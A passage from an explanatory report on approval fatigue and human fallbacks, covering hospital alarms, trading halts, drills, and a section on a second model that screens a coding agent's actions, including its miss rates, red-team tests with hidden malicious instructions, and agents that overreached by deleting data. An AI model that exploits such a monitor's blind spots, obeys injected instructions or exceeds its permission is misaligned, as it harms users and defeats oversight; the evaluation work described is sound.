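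Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, studied a 20-bed heart and transplant unit for ten weeks before and ten weeks after a similar change. The hospital adjusted 17 monitor settings and retrained the nurses. Alarms fell by about a third, from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day. Nearly all of the reduction came from eight alarm types that the hospital had switched off. Alarms of all other types fell only from 60.5 to 58.8 per patient per day. The hospital also overlooked one bedside monitor, much as Knight's technician had missed the eighth server, but this mistake added only 130 alarms.

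The nurses' opinions of the alarms barely changed. Half of the 24 who completed both surveys still wanted more training on the monitors. Sowan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone missed an emergency, so the study can't show whether the unit became safer.

A randomised trial in Melbourne did measure harm to patients. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examined pressure pads that alert nurses when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Eighteen wards began with their usual number of alarms. A random draw then determined when each pair of wards would change, and whether it would use fewer alarms or none. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted that the alarms would have to prevent two falls per 1,000 patient days to justify their cost.

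| | Extra falls per 1,000 patient days | Upper confidence limit | Within the committee's margin of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 | Just |
| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 | Not shown |

Neither increase was distinguishable from chance. Patients on wards without alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less. But the wards did not fully comply. Those told to use fewer alarms met their target in 22 of 45 months, and those told to use none did so in 29 of 45. Patients on the wards without alarms were also less likely to have a call bell within reach, which could have caused some falls. The trial therefore supports using fewer of these alarms, but does not show whether a ward can safely remove them.

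Few trials measure harm. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of nine intensive care studies, found that they rarely assessed patient outcomes. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found that benefits varied and that there was little evidence on whether they lasted. Switching alarms off lowers the alarm count, so a lower count doesn't show that patients are safer. Similarly, a company that cut its engineers' approval requests by 60% would need to check whether dangerous commands were still being caught.

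### Limits and halts in trading

A hard limit works even when nobody is paying attention. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block any that exceed preset financial limits or look erroneous. The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. The router built up unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so Knight's $2 million account limit would have stopped the router almost at once if the firm had connected that limit to its automatic controls.

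Regulators impose these controls on all brokers at once, so there is no comparison group and the evidence comes mainly from accidents. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and created an order for $444 billion. Hard limits blocked $255 billion of it, though they should have rejected the whole order. The bank's software also displayed a list of warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without reading to the end, and the warnings did not stop the remaining $189 billion. That part went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The drawback of hard limits is that they also block genuine orders of unusual size.

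American exchanges also stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% brings a second halt, and at 20% trading ends for the day. The exchanges halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened.

Trading resumed smoothly each time, and prices never fell far enough to trigger the second halt. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the mechanism had worked as intended. It found no significant sign of a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so bring it on. But the halts did not prevent further losses, and the index closed 9.5% down on 12 March and 12% down on 16 March. Nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt, and governments and central banks were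 intervening in the same weeks.

Badly chosen limits can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close that investors could take a first halt as a sign that they might soon be unable to sell. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

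Trading halts on individual shares can also interact. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so traders struggled to value funds while some of those shares were not trading. Each halt followed a sensible rule, as did each generator that disconnected in Spain.

Operators could set comparable limits for AI agents, such as a maximum number of deletions an hour. That would have contained the damage to Summer Yue's inbox, but it would not have stopped the single call that deleted PocketOS's database. A halt helps only if somebody uses the pause to find the fault.

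### Practising for rare failures

Casner's results suggest that pilots get less from simulator exercises they can predict. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 20 pilots. Those who practised varied failures without knowing what was coming did better in a surprise test than those who practised in a predictable order. The experiment was small and the test came soon after the training, so it gives little evidence of how long the benefit lasts.

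Maternity care offers evidence from real emergencies. In shoulder dystocia, a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth and staff have minutes to free it. Southmead Hospital in Bristol required its maternity staff to practise on a mannequin every year. Tim Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the share of babies injured in births with shoulder dystocia fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. The study only compared the years before and after the training began, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

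In a larger trial, researchers introduced the same team's wider training programme at 12 Scottish maternity units in random order, but found no clear reduction in the share of full-term babies who were in poor condition five minutes after birth. This suggests that a drill that works where enthusiasts designed it may achieve less elsewhere. It doesn't refute the Bristol result, because the two studies measured different outcomes and the Scottish units had to run the courses themselves.

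Software companies can practise on the real system. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In September 2014 Amazon had to restart many of the machines it rented out. It restarted 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of those did not come back, but Netflix reported no downtime. Its engineers had already had to build software that could survive the loss of a server.

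This is one company's account of one success. Random shutdowns also mostly test independent failures, while the longest outages in this field tend to involve a shared cause, as Microsoft's did in November 2026. Some drills will also cause small failures. A company that relies on an AI agent could run an equivalent drill by switching the agent off without warning during a normal workday and seeing whether the team can do its work.

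### Daily briefings and checklists

According to high-reliability theory, staff should look for signs of trouble while things are going well. Many hospitals try to do this with "huddles", short daily meetings in which staff discuss what might go wrong. *Feasibility and implementation of a daily safety brief at a children's hospital-in-a-hospital* summarises a review by Franklin and colleagues that covered 24 studies. The review found generally positive results for huddles on single units, but most of the studies compared the same staff before and after huddles began, without a control group.

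Two later studies have the same design. Lee, Dahinten and colleagues (2023), in *A Safety Huddle Intervention in In-Patient Surgical Units*, followed 89 nurses in Seoul through a 12-week programme and assessed nine outcomes. If huddles had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 37%. Abdel Wahab, Fakhry and Saad (2026), in *Structured shift huddle training and its influence on nurses’ knowledge*, tested 82 nurses at a heart hospital in Egypt before and after training. They acknowledge that such designs make it difficult to establish cause.

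Hospitals often start a safety programme after a bad period, when results would probably improve anyway. Incident reports are also an unreliable measure, because a meeting that encourages people to speak up may increase reports while reducing accidents. Lamming, Montague and colleagues (2021), in *Fidelity and the impact of patient safety huddles*, add that researchers have paid too little attention to whether wards hold the meetings as planned. The time required is easier to establish, since a daily ten-minute meeting of 12 people uses two hours of staff time.

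Studies of surgical checklists show how much a study's design can matter. With a checklist, the surgical team pauses before and after an operation to confirm details and raise concerns. In eight hospitals around the world, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgeons adopted one. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, the rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. A randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals found a large drop in complications. Checklists can therefore probably help, but not everywhere. One plausible reason for the Ontario result is that staff ticked the boxes without having the conversation, much as people with approval fatigue grant permission requests without considering them.

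### Screening an AI agent's actions

Anthropic tries to reduce approval fatigue by asking people for approval less often. In its coding agent, a second model checks any action that could do real damage. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the decision to approve a command. This makes the second model more independent than an engineer who relies on the agent's description, although two models from one developer may still miss the same problems.

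The system's false-alarm rate of 0.4% was measured on 10,000 ordinary actions, but its miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. It missed about nine of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreaching that nobody noticed. The system might do worse on such cases.

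In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic found no change to the system's instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

Anthropic paid two outside organisations to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the system, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts against each of three models succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against the latest models without screening,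 so the second test is little evidence of how much the screening helped.

The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of flagged sessions with screening and 6.3% of those with manual approval, but users chose which arrangement to work under, and the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of screened ones, for example, serious harm would appear in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all screened ones, and screening's apparent advantage would disappear. Anthropic has not published its flagging rate for either kind of session.

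Screening probably stops more of the obvious dangers than hurried approval does, judging by these results and the experiment in which testers blocked about one dangerous command in seven. The evidence does not show that screening works better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic also reports that business teams using the system complete about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt it may already have been more productive.

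After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system falls back to manual approval, which it was built to replace. Scattered false alarms would rarely cause this, since at a rate of 0.4% it would take about 5,000 actions to produce 20. More often, presumably, the agent keeps attempting something the system classifies as dangerous, or the system keeps blocking one harmless step. Either way, the user has to decide a difficult case after perhaps hours of approving nothing, which is the situation Bainbridge described. If no user is present, the software ends the process instead.

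### Restoring people's capacity to oversee

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes strengthening the human reviewer instead. It argues that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would make approval fatigue worse over time.

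They sort their proposals into six groups. Three cover training, records of how reviewers behave, and the choice of which actions need a person's approval. The other three include these measures:

- Deliberate friction makes the reviewer think before approving, for example by recording their own decision before they see the agent's.
- Rotation moves people between tasks, and between working with and without AI, so that they rest and keep their skills.
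- Separate roles ensure that the person who approves an action does not benefit from it, and that the employer does not reward them for approving quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper reports no experiments, but other researchers have tested several of these ideas. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who had to decide before seeing an AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it accepted fewer of its wrong answers than people who received the advice with an explanation, but they also liked these designs less. In 1996 Parasuraman and colleagues returned an automated monitoring task to people for ten minutes in the middle of a flight simulation. Once the task was automated again, those people caught more of the automation's failures than people whose task had stayed automated. Mackworth had shown earlier that breaks help, and Wolfe's team found that bursts of known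 targets reduce misses but increase false alarms.

None of those experiments involved people supervising AI agents over months. The case for separate roles for approving agents' actions rests on reasoning about incentives, not on a comparable trial. Mitchell and colleagues introduce two proposals that have no track record yet: recording whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire. They warn that such records amount to workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse them to judge performance.

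Friction also takes time. The 12 remote workers in the earlier hypothetical fleet took 30 seconds per request, so together they could answer 24 a minute, more than the 17 that arrived. If friction added 15 seconds to each request, they could answer only 16 a minute, and the queue would grow on an ordinary day. Friction is therefore practical only for a small share of decisions.

An operation could combine the two approaches by using a screening system for routine actions and a slower human review for the few that are irreversible. Because reviewers would then see so few cases, it would be more important to plant errors for them to catch and to have them regularly work without automated help. Nobody has yet published a trial of the combination.

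### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to recognise anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

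Both articles were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that effective oversight be possible, but it doesn't set a share of failures that an overseer must catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for paying little attention to whether people can meet these demands at each decision. For most remote biometric identifications, the Act does require two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the Act's rules for high-risk systems, even if it could delete a company's database.

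Guidance for industrial plants deals more directly with fallbacks. In December 2025 America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies in six other countries published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, plan for the AI to fail, and guard against the loss of manual skills.

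In an international consensus report from Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent among ten principles for managing AI agents. They acknowledge that the practices and evidence behind these principles vary considerably in maturity. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that an organisation loses control over part of the system once its agents deal with those of another organisation, such as a supplier, because it can stop only its own.

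### Seventy-two hours without AI

A recent proposal for chemical plants would replace general promises of human control with a test of whether the plant can run for 72 hours without AI, within agreed limits on errors. Managers would define in advance what triggers a switch to manual operation, such as corrupted sensor data or unstable control. Operators at the console could switch the AI off without waiting for specialists. The plant would record how many of its staff had taken part in such drills and how long it took to reach stable manual control, with 30 minutes as a possible target. Afterwards, the AI would return only as an adviser until staff had compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

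The 72-hour test would expose missing skills and dependencies that a written plan can conceal. But no plant has published results from it, and the exercise described in the proposal is imagined. There is also no evidence that 72 hours is the right length. It is three times as long as the Microsoft outage, but shorter than the weeks it can take to recover from a cyberattack.

The pass mark would also have to specify how much work the organisation must still do. Otherwise a fallback as safe and slow as the one British air traffic control used in 2023 would pass.

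The test can also do harm. A hospital that switched off a useful diagnostic aid for three days might miss illnesses it would otherwise have found. It could start with one ward for one shift, with extra staff on call, and extend the test only if errors stayed within the limit. Eventually the test would have to run without the extra staff, because they would not be there in a real failure.
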